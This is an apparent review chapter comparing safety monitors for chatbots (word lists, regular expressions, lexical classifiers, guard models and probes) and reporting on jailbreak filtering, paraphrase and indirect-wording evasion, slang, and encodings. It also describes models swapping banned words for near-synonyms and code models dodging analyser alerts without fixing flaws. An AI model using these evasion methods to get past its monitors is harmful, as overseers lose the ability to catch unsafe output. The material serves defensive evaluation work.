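On familiar data, the choice of classifier makes little difference to accuracy. Gemma makes about 40 fewer errors than LightGBM on 5,924 prompts but costs five times as much. The word-based SVM scores only one F1 point below Gemma and costs one-eightieth as much.

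These scores do not guarantee few false alarms in use. LightGBM wrongly flagged 68 of the 2,756 harmless prompts in the familiar set, a false positive rate of 2.5%. At that rate, if one request in a thousand were harmful, fewer than 4 in every 100 requests it flagged would actually be harmful.

The costs are rough estimates. Majhi and colleagues timed single requests on a 32-core server and on A100 graphics processors, then applied the hourly prices of smaller rented machines. A machine with a graphics processor rents for about five times as much as one without, so LightGBM costs less than Mamba even though it takes twice as long. The estimates are also based on each machine handling one request at a time. Graphics processors can handle many at once, so the cost gap might be smaller for a busy service. Without a graphics processor, Mamba would take 1.7 seconds per request and cost $336 per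 million.

### What the regular expressions added

The regular expressions searched for phrases typical of prompt injection (text meant to override a model's instructions) and for fragments of operating-system commands. They caught 1 of the 3,196 harmful prompts in the source-shift set and flagged none of the 100 harmless ones.

That result reflects these particular patterns more than regular expressions in general. The source-shift set consists largely of direct requests for something harmful, which can be made without injection phrases or system commands. A list of subject words would have caught more of them and probably raised more false alarms. The patterns flagged none of the 100 harmless prompts, which is statistically compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 3%.

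On the familiar set, placing the regular expressions in front of LightGBM lowered F1 from 0.968 to 0.909. The patterns blocked 1,051 of the 5,924 prompts before they reached LightGBM. If LightGBM's own decisions stayed roughly the same, the drop in F1 implies at least 400 more false alarms, so around four in ten of the blocked prompts were harmless and LightGBM would have passed them. The overall false positive rate would have risen from 2.5% to about 17%. However, the average time per request fell from 49 to 32 milliseconds because LightGBM had fewer prompts to process.

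The patterns were also sensitive to spelling. They determined the result for about 18% of the prompts in the familiar set, but only 4.5% of the same prompts after they were disguised.

### Which models had seen the answers

On the source-shift set, Mamba scored an F1 of 0.981, against 0.424 for the best lexical classifier. A program that flagged everything would score 0.985, because 97% of the set is harmful. Majhi and colleagues acknowledge this. Separate results for the harmful and harmless prompts are more informative.

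| Monitor | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | 0.03% | 0 |
| SVM on words | 27% | 7 |
| LightGBM | 26% | 3 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 48% | about 19 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 67% | about 21 |
| Mamba-130M | 98% | 42 |
| PromptGuard-86M | 100% | 100 |

PromptGuard, a ready-made detector from Meta, scored an F1 of 0.984 by flagging every prompt. Mamba did distinguish between the two groups, but a filter that blocks 42 of 100 harmless requests would be unusable in a chatbot. The figures in the last column are also imprecise because there were so few harmless prompts.

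Mamba had probably been trained on prompts from the supposedly new sources, too. Majhi and colleagues report results on all three sets from a single trained copy of Mamba. The last phase of its training used "jailbreak" and disguised prompts, and before that phase Mamba scored only 0.106 on the source-shift set. Majhi and colleagues do not say explicitly which collections the last phase used. If it used the familiar training data, as Mamba's high score on the familiar set suggests, it included prompts from all nine collections, and probably many of the prompts in the source-shift test.

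When Majhi and colleagues trained Gemma on all nine collections, its F1 on the source-shift set rose from 0.795 to 0.997, and DeBERTa's rose from 0.645 to 0.969. They warn that these scores are not directly comparable with those of lexical classifiers trained on four collections. But their appendix also reports a score of 0.991 for LightGBM on the source-shift set, in an experiment built on the familiar training data. A lexical classifier trained on the same sources therefore apparently did slightly better than Mamba. The study gives no evidence that Mamba performs better on sources absent from its training data.

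The results on the disguised set have a similar problem, because the lexical classifiers may have been trained on disguised prompts while the transformers were not. Majhi and colleagues conclude from LightGBM's 26-point lead over Gemma that lexical classifiers resist disguise much better than transformers, and they describe this as a test of models trained on plain text. But they also say that they trained the lexical classifiers separately for each task and chose a separate threshold for LightGBM on disguised text, and their dataset table includes 27,641 disguised training prompts. Mamba's training explicitly included disguised prompts, but nothing indicates that the transformers' training did.

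In two further experiments, the appendix again reports a very different figure, with LightGBM scoring about 0.35 on the disguised set, compared with 0.948 in the main results. This version was probably trained only on plain text. If so, a lexical classifier not trained on disguised text does much worse than the transformers, which scored about 0.69. The transformers also lose a lot of accuracy, because altered spelling breaks words into unfamiliar tokens, but the study does not show that counting words solves this problem.

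Llama-Guard-3-1B, one of the ready-made guard models, also has a suspicious score, an F1 of exactly zero on all three sets. A fault in the test set-up seems more likely than the explanation Majhi and colleagues give, which is that the model's categories cover harmful content but not attempts to override instructions. That could account for a low score on jailbreak wording, but hardly for a zero on the source-shift set, which contains many plain requests for harmful content. In a separate study that drew on three of the same five collections, a version of Llama Guard caught 96% of harmful requests.

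### The staged pipeline

Majhi and colleagues combined their monitors into a pipeline called GuardChain. A request goes first to the regular expressions, then to LightGBM. The pipeline blocks the request if LightGBM's score is above 0.65 and allows it if the score is below 0.35. Only the uncertain cases in between go to Mamba.

| Set-up | Familiar F1 | Source-shift F1 | Disguised F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
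| LightGBM alone | 0.968 | 0.412 | 0.948 |
| Regular expressions, then LightGBM | 0.909 | 0.435 | 0.942 |
| All three stages | 0.911 | 0.573 | 0.942 |
| Mamba alone | 0.960 | 0.981 | 0.927 |

On familiar data, the complete pipeline is less accurate than LightGBM or Mamba alone, and slower than Mamba. An SVM on words would be more accurate and use far less computation. Mamba can help little because only 1.9% of familiar requests reach it, and it never receives those the regular expressions have already blocked. When a pipeline's first stage can block requests on its own, all of that stage's false alarms become the pipeline's. Letting the regular expressions only send requests on for closer inspection would have been safer.

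The third stage does help on the source-shift set, where about 20% of requests reach Mamba and the number of harmful prompts caught rises from 889 to 1,286. The average cost is $3.58 per million requests, about half the cost of sending everything to Mamba. The pipeline still misses 60% of the harmful prompts, mostly because LightGBM classifies them as harmless with high confidence.

Majhi and colleagues put the share of such confident mistakes higher, at 72%, or 2,307 prompts. But 2,307 is the total number of prompts that the first two stages missed. Mamba then caught 397 of these, which was possible only because LightGBM had classified them with low confidence, so at most 1,910 of the misses were confident.

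Sending more cases to Mamba recovers some of the loss. Narrowing the uncertain range from 0.15 either side of 0.5 to 0.05 lowers source-shift F1 from 0.573 to 0.478, while familiar F1 stays at 0.91. But no range of this kind would send Mamba a text that LightGBM scores close to zero, and the toastie example shows how easily unfamiliar words produce a low score.

Combining monitors helps only if they make different mistakes. Majhi and colleagues found that 23% of the errors made by an SVM and Mamba on familiar data overlapped, and they describe the errors as largely separate. If 23% is the share of all prompts that either model got wrong, both models misclassified about 90 of the same prompts. Two monitors with the same error rates but independent errors would have shared about 9. The second model is therefore useful, but much less so than one with independent errors would be.

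### When the classifier reads the answer

Tests on text written by models are more relevant to output filters. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, Luo and Gowda (2026) gave four small language models harmful and harmless prompts from the JailbreakBench benchmark and scored the answers with TF-IDF and logistic regression. The labels came from simple automatic rules that looked for refusals and for harmful or instruction-like content.

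The detector did much worse than the lexical classifiers in Majhi and colleagues' familiar test. Its AUROC (0.5 is chance) was 0.702 on answers from distilgpt2, an old model with little safety training, and 0.670 on answers from Gemma, which rarely produced anything harmful.

The area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision across all levels of recall, was lower still, at 0.180 for distilgpt2 and 0.051 for Gemma. Random guessing would score roughly the same as the proportion of answers that were harmful, which was 0.02 for Gemma. So the detector did somewhat better than chance, but at any useful level of recall most of its flags would have been wrong. On distilgpt2, precision was high only when the detector flagged very few answers.

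These numbers are based on only 16 harmful answers from distilgpt2 and 4 from Gemma. With 4 answers, the margin of error on the AUROC is roughly ±0.3, so the Gemma result does not rule out chance. A detector trained on distilgpt2's answers scored 0.82 on Gemma's, higher than the 0.670 reported for Gemma itself, which also suggests that the results are very noisy.

The detector had largely learned to recognise instructions, whatever they were for. Luo and Gowda examined the 50 terms that most raised a text's score and found no explicit words for harm. About a third were phrases typical of tutorials, such as "start by" and "here are". Terms that lowered the score included "unfortunately", which is common in refusals, and words from formal essays, such as "therefore".

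The detector wrongly flagged one refusal as a successful jailbreak. The model had refused to help with a threatening message, then offered a list of places to get support, introduced by "here are". The detector also tended to miss harmful answers written as stories or descriptions. Only 3 of the 16 harmful answers from distilgpt2 and 1 of the 4 from Gemma contained any of the four tutorial phrases that Luo and Gowda searched for.

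The study also tested a detector that looks for inconsistencies between several answers to the same prompt. It caught more harmful answers but raised many more false alarms. Neither method was a trained neural classifier, so the study cannot show how much better one would have done on the same outputs.

As in the Qwen team's tests, neural guard models tend to score lower on responses than on requests. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) compares guards of equal size on three benchmarks that label both, and the scores on responses are lower on all three. In the results in *RealGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 3 also does worse on responses, catching 54% of harmful responses and 63% of harmful requests, but Roblox Guard 1.0 has a slightly higher F1 on responses than on requests.

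### Good detectors or easy benchmarks

Several other studies have found that methods based on word counts perform nearly as well as neural methods. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared probes with Naive Bayes. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity while it processes a request, and Naive Bayes is a simple method based on counts of words and short phrases.

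Naive Bayes estimates how common each term is in harmful and in harmless training texts. If a term makes up a share p of harmful text and q of harmless text, each occurrence adds ln(p/q) to the score. A term that is 20 times as common in harmful text adds about 3, and one that is equally common in both adds nothing. The score is a weighted sum of counts, as in the linear models above. The method is called naive because it treats each word as independent of the others.

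When the training and test requests came from the same collections, the probes were more than 98% accurate, and Naive Bayes scored between 84% and 100%, with most combinations above 95%. The probes did far worse on new collections, detecting between 0% and 31% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43% of those in AdvBench, depending on the language model and the training data.

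Wang, Wei and colleagues do not report how Naive Bayes performed on the new collections, so their study shows that probes generalise badly but not whether word counts generalise any better. The probes' poor results were not due to the new requests being hard to judge. When the researchers asked three language models whether each request was harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on both collections.

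*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) explains that probes are usually kept simple because a powerful probe might learn the task by itself, and its success would then reveal little about the model. The Naive Bayes result suggests also comparing probes with a classifier that counts words. If the classifier works as well as a probe, even a simple probe's success is weak evidence that the model represents harm itself.

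The tests were easy partly because the harmful and harmless requests came from different sources. People who write harmful requests for a test set tend to use one style, and general question sets have another. A classifier can learn to tell the two sets apart without learning what makes a request harmful. Wang, Wei and colleagues showed that this happens with probes. They replaced the harmful content of requests with something benign but kept the sentence structure, and the probes still labelled most of the altered requests as harmful.

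Majhi and colleagues measured how easy their own tests were by training a logistic regression on a limited number of terms. On the familiar set, flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.697. The regression scored 0.784 with 10 terms, 0.896 with 100 and 0.962 with 20,000. On the source-shift set, its F1 peaked at 0.392 with 500 terms and fell when thousands more were added.

A separate test on personal data was even easier. Ten terms gave an F1 of 0.988, and Majhi and colleagues conclude that regular expressions are enough for that task. A test on toxic language was much harder, and the logistic regression never scored above 0.52, however many terms it used.

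The toxicity test also shows that monitors with nearly equal F1 scores can behave very differently. An SVM scored 0.603 and a version of Gemma trained for the task scored 0.600. The SVM caught half of the toxic texts, and 77% of its flags were correct. Gemma caught 93%, but only 44% of its flags were correct. An operator worried about annoying users with false alarms would prefer the SVM, while one with a second stage to remove them would prefer Gemma.

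In *Baszta*, a Polish study, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) trained a neural classifier to detect hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm, and compared it with TF-IDF and logistic regression baselines. The new data was *Gadzi Język*, a set of 520 harmful prompts written as instructions to a chatbot. In the table, macro F1 is the plain average over the five categories. Micro F1 pools all the decisions, so common categories count for more.

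| Classifier | Familiar data, macro F1 | New data, macro F1 | New data, micro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF and logistic regression | 0.868 | 0.462 | 0.642 |
| Neural classifier | 0.911 | 0.496 | 0.778 |
| "Crime" on every text | | about 0.20 | 0.910 |

The neural model's macro F1 is only about 4 points higher on familiar data and 3 points higher on new data. Górski and colleagues conclude that the task is largely a matter of vocabulary when training and test data are alike. They also say the micro scores are of little use. Since 97% of the new prompts involve crime, a program that always answers "crime" beats both classifiers. The macro scores are also shaky because the vulgarity category has only four examples but makes up a fifth of the average.

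The size of the gap on new data depends on the thresholds. The neural model's macro F1 is 0.496 with thresholds fitted to a balanced mix and 0.699 with thresholds fitted to part of *Gadzi Język* itself. But *Gadzi Język* contains almost no safe text, and the thresholds fitted to it flag crime in every safe text. The thresholds fitted to the balanced mix are closer to what an operator could use.

These results show that word counts are a strong baseline on some benchmarks, and that those benchmarks are poor tests of whether a monitor recognises harm. A cheap lexical classifier may still be a sensible choice for a company whose traffic closely resembles its labelled examples. The company would have to check regularly that it still does, because the classifier's confidence scores can stay high even when the traffic changes.

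### Filtering the request, the answer or both

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested learned filters but no word lists or regular expressions. They disguised 417 harmful requests with published jailbreak methods, then applied each filter to the disguised request and to the model's answer. An attempt passed only if the filter missed both.

The table shows their average results over nine jailbreak methods used against one model, Vicuna-7B. The false positive rates come from a separate test on 417 harmless requests about similar topics, without jailbreaks.

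| Filter | Flagged the request | Flagged the answer | Flagged neither | False positive rate on requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 57% | 45% | 34% | 5% |
| LlamaGuard | 78% | 70% | 13% | 6% |
| o3, a general reasoning model | 97% | 86% | 1% | 14% |

Checking answers as well as requests catches more attempts. It reduced the share that LlamaGuard let through from 22% to 13%, and the share that OpenAI Moderation let through from 43% to 34%. The benefit was small for o3 because it had already flagged nearly everything at the request stage.

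The percentages cover all attempts, including those where the jailbreak failed and the model wrote nothing harmful, so the lower figures for answers do not mean that the filters were worse at judging them. GPT-4, used as a separate judge, rated only about 69% of the attempts on Vicuna as successful. An output filter should pass a refusal, but this way of counting treats that as a miss. The share of attempts that neither check flagged therefore overstates how often harmful text would have reached a user.

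Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every jailbreak method they tried, and that earlier studies, which tested models without filters, probably overestimated the danger. Both points are fair for these attacks, but most of the methods were designed to get past a model's safety training rather than a filter, so an attacker who adapts to the filter might do better.

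A low pass rate is also of little use if a filter blocks everything. PromptGuard let almost no jailbreaks through in most of the tests, but it flagged all of the harmless requests as well. Xin and colleagues found that even the better filters reacted to words such as "bomb" in historical questions. They give no false positive rate for answers, or for requests and answers checked together. A filter that checks both has two chances to block a harmless conversation, so LlamaGuard's combined rate could be well above 6%.

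Delays differed far more than detection rates. Both checks together took LlamaGuard 0.03 seconds per sample, OpenAI Moderation about half a second and o3 more than seven seconds. At $0.0096 per sample, o3 would cost $9,600 per million conversations, compared with $0.17 per million requests for the SVM that Majhi and colleagues priced. Few services could afford to run o3 on all their traffic, but it could review the small share that a cheaper monitor flags.

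## Rewording that keeps the meaning

Companies usually want to ban a meaning, such as advice to eat a sandwich, but a pattern monitor can only match particular wordings. Rewording replaces words with other correctly spelled words, so normalisation does not help. A word list fails once none of its entries remain in the text. Learned monitors also flag far fewer harmful requests when the wording is less blunt, although they are supposed to do better than word lists. This weakness is separate from the trouble with unfamiliar sources that Majhi and colleagues found.

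### Counting the ways to recommend a sandwich

Suppose the company's chatbot writes, "On a sunny day, you should eat a sandwich in the park." Each part of the sentence has everyday alternatives.

| Part | Ways to say it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | on a sunny day, when the sun is out, in fine weather | 3 |
| Advice | you should, you ought to, it's best to, I'd advise you to | 4 |
| Verb | eat, have, enjoy | 3 |
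| Food | a sandwich, a toastie, a filled roll, a panini, cheese between two slices of bread | 5 |
| Place | in the park, on the grass, in the gardens | 3 |

Any choice in one row can be combined with any choice in the others, which gives 3 × 4 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 540 sentences. The weather can also go at the end of the sentence, which doubles the total to 1,080. The sentences differ slightly in meaning, but all of them recommend a sandwich, and only 216 contain the banned word.

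The operator needs only one entry for each way of naming the food, not 1,080. Four of the five names in the table are fixed phrases and easy to list. The fifth is a description, which can be worded in many ways, just as a sentence can. Ten fillings, three ways to say "two slices" and five kinds of bread give 150 wordings. A description with k parts and m options for each has mᵏ wordings, so six parts with five options each give 15,625, more than the 10,000 entries that Bedrock's custom list can hold.

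A broader rule can replace many entries, but it also matches harmless text. A rule that flags any sentence with both a kind of bread and a filling would catch all 150 descriptions. It would also block "Buy bread and cheese on the way home" and a recipe for onion soup. Requiring the word "between" would let the recipe through, but it would also miss any description that puts the cheese "inside" the bread. A list also can't include new names that people haven't coined yet.

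Sometimes a harmful message and a harmless one have identical wording, so no rule based on the text alone can tell them apart. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), a study of how language models moderate slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed, points out that the same string can carry opposite meanings depending on who writes it.

### When the filter changes the text

A ban can also change what a model writes. A language model picks each token according to a set of probabilities. In *Nevermind*, Kim (2024) banned words by setting the probabilities of their tokens to zero while the model generated its answer. The model misspelled the words or used similar ones instead. Kim illustrates this with a sample conversation and does not report how often it happens, and the models are now old, but the mechanism does not depend on the model.

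Suppose a chatbot asked to suggest a lunch would answer "sandwich" with probability 80%, "toastie" with 15% and "salad" with 5%. Removing "sandwich" from the options raises the other two probabilities proportionally, to 75% and 25%. A toastie is a toasted sandwich, so three-quarters of the answers still recommend a sandwich without using the banned word.

An output filter that checks finished text doesn't change these probabilities. But if the service asks the model to try again after every block, the result is the same, because the filter rejects every "sandwich" and 75% of the answers that eventually get through recommend a toastie. Lunghi and colleagues saw a similar effect in code, where models used analysers' alerts to avoid the flagged pattern without fixing the weakness.

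In another test, Kim gave models a passage that recommended eating a sandwich in a park, told them never to output the word "sandwich", and asked what the passage recommended. Most models with fewer than 70 billion parameters used the word anyway, and GPT-4 did best. Kim scored the answers by searching them for "sandwich", so a model could pass by calling the sandwich "a piece of food". Searching for the word is a fair way to test whether a model followed the instruction, but it wouldn't reliably show whether the model had stopped recommending sandwiches.

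Kim tried two remedies. The first replaced a banned word with "... nevermind, let", which pushed the model towards another subject but left traces of the original idea in the answer. The second used a smaller model to draft the next ten tokens. If the draft was heading for a banned topic, the system made all the drafted tokens less likely. The answers then stayed off the topic, but generation slowed from 10.1 to 3.5 tokens per second.

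### The same request at three levels of bluntness

Learned monitors do not need an exact match, so rewording should affect them less. Karne (2026) tested this in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* with 647 harmful requests from three public collections. Each request had three versions. The indirect version implies the aim, the direct version states it plainly, and the blunt version states it without softening it. One of the three was the original, and a language model wrote the other two.

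Two language models, including the main rewriter, checked that the intent had stayed the same. Two people then checked a sample of 100 sets. One judged the intent unchanged in 97% of them and the other in 100%. They usually agreed that the indirect version was the least explicit, but often rated the direct version more explicit than the blunt one. The contrast between indirect wording and the other two is therefore more reliable than the contrast between direct and blunt.

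Karne sent each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B-IT, a model from Google, and counted a request as answered if at least one reply gave the harmful help. Gemma answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused 344 requests in their blunt form but answered them in a softer form. A monitor is most useful for these requests, because it adds little when the model would refuse anyway.

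The study compared seven monitors. Four are guard models that read only the request. Two probes and a method called Latent Guard instead read Gemma's internal activity. Karne set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and kept that threshold for all three levels.

| Monitor | Indirect flagged | Direct flagged | Blunt flagged | Missed of the 344 |
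|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 43% | 79% | 94% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 45% | 94% | 99% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 44% | 72% | 87% | 261 |

Every monitor flagged fewer requests as the wording softened. Llama Guard 3 looked excellent on blunt requests but missed 93% of the 344 softened ones. Even gpt-oss-safeguard, the best of the seven monitors, missed 44%. Repeating a run changed 17% to 25% of gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts, so Karne used the majority verdict from three runs.

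None of the seven is a word list. A list of explicit harm words would miss nearly all the indirect versions, because Karne told the rewriting model to avoid such words in them.

Karne tested whether indirect requests are really milder, in which case a monitor could reasonably pass them. Two automatic graders compared Gemma's answers with the original requests instead of the softened ones. For 297 of the 344 requests, both graders rated at least one answer harmful. Human annotators checked 200 of the answers and rated nearly all of them harmful.

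Bluntness alone may not explain the drop. The indirect versions are the longest, with a median of 46 tokens against 32 for the blunt ones, and they often use a hypothetical, a story or a pretext, so a guard may be reacting to that framing as well as to the softer words. Karne did find more direct evidence inside Qwen3Guard by measuring the average difference in its internal activity between indirect and blunt versions. Adding that difference to the guard's activity on indirect requests that Gemma had answered, with the text unchanged, raised the share flagged from 26% to 100%. The same adjustment calculated from harmless requests alone raised it to 96%, while a random change of the same size had almost no effect. Karne treats this as supporting evidence, not proof, because it is one intervention on one guard.

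Loosening the thresholds reduces misses but flags many more harmless requests. Even with thresholds set to flag 10% of harmless requests, the four guard models missed more than a third of the 344 on average. The results also depend on which harmless text is used to set the thresholds. The original thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of chatbot conversations. After Karne reset them to flag 1% of that collection, the best monitor missed 258 of the 344.

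The pattern also held for a second chatbot, Qwen3-32B. It refused 470 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when they were worded more softly, and the best guard missed 195 of these.

### Why a second monitor helped so little

A second monitor can catch some requests that the first misses. Karne tested all 21 pairs of monitors, flagging a request when either monitor did. WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard together missed 108 of the 344, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone. But the pair flagged 1.8% of the harmless requests, and at the same false-alarm rate gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed only 116.

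The pair missed 163 when its thresholds were tightened so that it flagged 1% in total. All seven monitors together, also flagging 1% in total, missed 184. Averaging two monitors' scores beat the best single monitor for only one of the 21 pairs. That pair was again WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, which missed 133 when their scores were averaged.

Karne attributes the result to the monitors missing the same kind of request. This explains part of it, since 15 of the 21 pairs missed more requests together than independent errors would predict. But most of the benefit is lost because the two monitors in a pair share one limit on false alarms, so each has to flag fewer requests than it would alone. Even if WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard had made independent errors at the tightened thresholds, the pair would still have missed about 149 requests, barely fewer than the better monitor alone.

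### Retraining on several wordings

Retraining worked better than stacking. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the remaining 197. Gemma had answered 105 of those 197 in indirect form. Karne trained several versions on different mixtures of harmful and harmless text, then reset each version's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the WildChat requests. The last two columns show false positive rates on indirectly worded harmless requests and on XSTest, whose harmless requests contain alarming words.

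| Training data | Recall on the 105 | Indirect harmless requests | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests, original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests, all three levels | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests, all three levels | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| As above, plus safeguards for alarming words | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

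Training on harmful requests at all three levels almost eliminated the misses, but it also made the guard more likely to flag harmless requests that were worded indirectly. Adding harmless requests at the same three levels to the training data fixed most of that. Recall was then 0.89, up from 0.24 in the original guard, but the false positive rate on XSTest had risen from 0.4% to 9.4%, or from 1 to roughly 23 of its 250 harmless requests.

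Lowering the original guard's threshold would also have raised its recall, so the two guards should be compared at similar false-alarm rates. When Karne loosened the original guard until it flagged 5% of ordinary harmless requests, it caught 62% of the 105 and wrongly flagged 8.0% of XSTest. The retrained guard caught considerably more of the 105, with nearly the same number of false alarms on XSTest.

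The safeguards in the last row are harmless requests with alarming words, also written at three levels, and a penalty for changing the scores of harmless text. They halved the false alarms on XSTest but lowered recall on requests that use persuasion. Karne also tried a simpler remedy, adding 1,350 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, taken from OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusal. This barely reduced false alarms on XSTest, and the guard lost all the recall it had gained on outside benchmarks, apparently because it had learned to treat indirect wording as harmless even when the request was harmful.

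The same rewriting procedure produced the training and test requests, so part of the gain could come from learning that procedure's style. Average recall on 24 outside benchmarks rose by less, from 44% to 55%. False positives can also increase much more for another guard. Llama Guard 3 improved from 5% to 91% on the 105 requests, but its false positive rate on XSTest rose from 1.6% to 29.6%.

### Do the same weaknesses affect answers?

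Karne's monitors all score requests, and the study tested none of them on answers. Both graders rated the answers to 297 requests harmful, so an output filter would often have had harmful text to find. But the graders saw the original request beside each answer and did not have to keep false alarms to 1%, so it is unknown how many of those answers a practical output filter would catch.

An output filter has one clear advantage, because a vague question can still get a specific answer, as in the lunch example. But a model may answer a fictional request with fiction, and the lexical detector in Luo and Gowda's study tended to miss harmful answers written as stories.

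*HaloGuard 2.0* describes a guard trained to judge the response instead of how harmful the request is. If a user asks for arson techniques and the model explains how investigators examine a fire, the response counts as safe. The guard's training data includes responses that use the vocabulary of a harmful subject but stay at a permitted level of detail. The verdict no longer depends directly on the wording of the request, but the wording of the response can still affect it.

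Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, measured how much guard models' verdicts change when a language model paraphrases the responses being judged. They also compared phrases by hand. Of two harmless refusals, one guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, low enough to count as unsafe.

The researchers tested six guards and counted a response as unstable if at least one paraphrase changed its verdict. Fewer than 1% of the responses that a guard had confidently classified as safe were unstable, compared with 36% to 75% of those it had confidently classified as unsafe. This is worse for an output filter than the reverse would be, because rewording a harmful answer often gets it through.

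If a response counts as unstable when any of its paraphrases changes the filter's verdict, the share of unstable responses rises with the number of paraphrases tested. If each paraphrase had an independent 10% chance of changing the verdict, testing ten would make about 65% of responses unstable. This share is a reasonable measure of the danger from someone who can keep trying, but it overstates the effect of one rewording.

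Some of the paraphrases also changed the meaning. A language model checked them, but on a standard test of sentence similarity, only 64% of the pairs it accepted had the same meaning. A stricter setting raised this to about 92%. In one example, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access" and the safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. The second sentence allows authorised people in, so a different score may be justified.

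Pinneri and Louizos then retrained the guards to give all paraphrases of a response similar scores. The average rate of changed verdicts fell by 45% to 81% across the six guards, and accuracy on a separate test rose by one to three percentage points in five of them. A guard can be perfectly consistent by labelling everything safe, and the guards drifted towards this and lost accuracy when the researchers trained them towards the plain average of the scores. The successful version used a more cautious target when a few paraphrases scored much safer than the rest.

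The improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar styles such as legal language and pirate talk. In all six guards, fewer unsafe verdicts changed, but in three, more of the confidently safe responses became unstable, which means more false alarms.

### Lists that follow a changing vocabulary

When people in online communities know that a filter is checking their words, they change their wording, though this evidence comes from human posts rather than model outputs. In 2012 Instagram restricted 17 terms common in communities that promote eating disorders, hiding some from search and adding warnings to others. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016) reports on a study of 2.5 million posts, which found that users replaced the terms with hundreds of variants, about 40 per term on average. Posts with the new tags drew 15% to 30% more likes and comments than posts with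 the originals. Most of the variants were misspellings, but the same cycle of restriction and replacement occurs with new words. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes the cycle continuing in video, where users also communicate through images and sounds that a text filter cannot check.

Euphemisms are harder for a keyword list to catch than misspellings because they are usually ordinary words. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation*, give the example of "pot", which can mean marijuana or a container. Banning the word blocks cooking advice, and people who use it to mean marijuana can switch to another word. The researchers built a tool that suggests new euphemisms to moderators by looking for words that fit where a known drug name would appear. At its best,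 40% to 45% of its top 20 suggestions were correct, so a person still had to check them.

Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, show how poorly word lists can perform when an entry is ambiguous. They collected 492 posts containing the name of a make-up brand that is also slang for fentanyl, and only 6.7% were about opioids. The best word-list strategy had an F1 of 0.126, the same as flagging all 492 posts. For an everyday verb that is also slang for heroin, the best F1 was 0.009. Four language models that read the whole post scored 0.82 to 0.97 on the brand name and 0.54 to 0.86 on the verb.

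Context also helps with entirely new words. Carpenter and colleagues took 160 posts, half of them about opioids, and replaced the slang with the names of Pokémon characters. The language models beat both word lists in the test. On average, they found 59% of the opioid posts, and 98% of the posts they flagged were about opioids.

Established slang can also get past commercial filters. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *New Terms, New Toxicity*, collected 974 Chinese expressions that look harmless but have acquired a harmful meaning, such as "Android" as an insult for people considered low-class. Five commercial moderation services caught between 0% and 26% of the harmful test sentences, while general language models caught between 56% and 92%. The service that scored 0% also caught none of the openly abusive sentences in a separate test, so its score is weak evidence of how slang affects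 filters. A small model that the researchers trained to look up unfamiliar terms on the web caught 93%. Looking terms up lets a filter keep up with new meanings without retraining, but each search takes time.

Coded language has a limit, because the intended readers have to understand it. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, altered 20 false statements about COVID-19 and asked language models to detect the misinformation and recover the original words. GPT-4o-mini missed half of the statements after an average of 2.7 code words or 4.4 paraphrased words, but it could recover the original from a single code word only 40% of the time. The study used language models in place of human readers, and people who share slang would understand more. A chatbot's user also has the whole conversation as context, so the limit may be weaker for model outputs.

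Users can also learn how to evade a filter by seeing what it blocks. Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, replaces blocked chat text with hash marks. For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) collected about two million chat messages and closely examined 94 users whose messages the filter had repeatedly masked. These users reworded blocked messages, switched to code words, and tried one version after another to see what the filter would allow. The researchers chose people likely to evade the filter, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary users do so. They still recommend regular expressions and frequently updated slang lists for known terms, because these are fast and need little computation, and would reserve language models for serious cases such as grooming.

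## Altered spelling, encodings and other languages

Rewording replaces a listed word with a different one. A text can also keep the word but change its form by altering some of its characters, encoding it or translating it. If a company has banned "sandwich", its pattern monitor misses all three forms because the characters no longer match the list. The three methods differ in how much of the original a filter can recover.

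| Change | What the filter receives | What it can restore | What it cannot restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered characters | "s@ndwich" | Look-alike letters, invisible characters, common symbol swaps | Missing letters, symbols with several readings |
| Reversible encoding | "c2FuZHdpY2g=" | Text in any encoding that it has a decoder for | Text in every other encoding |
| Translation | "kanapka" (Polish) | Capital letters and accents | The English word |

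### Altered characters

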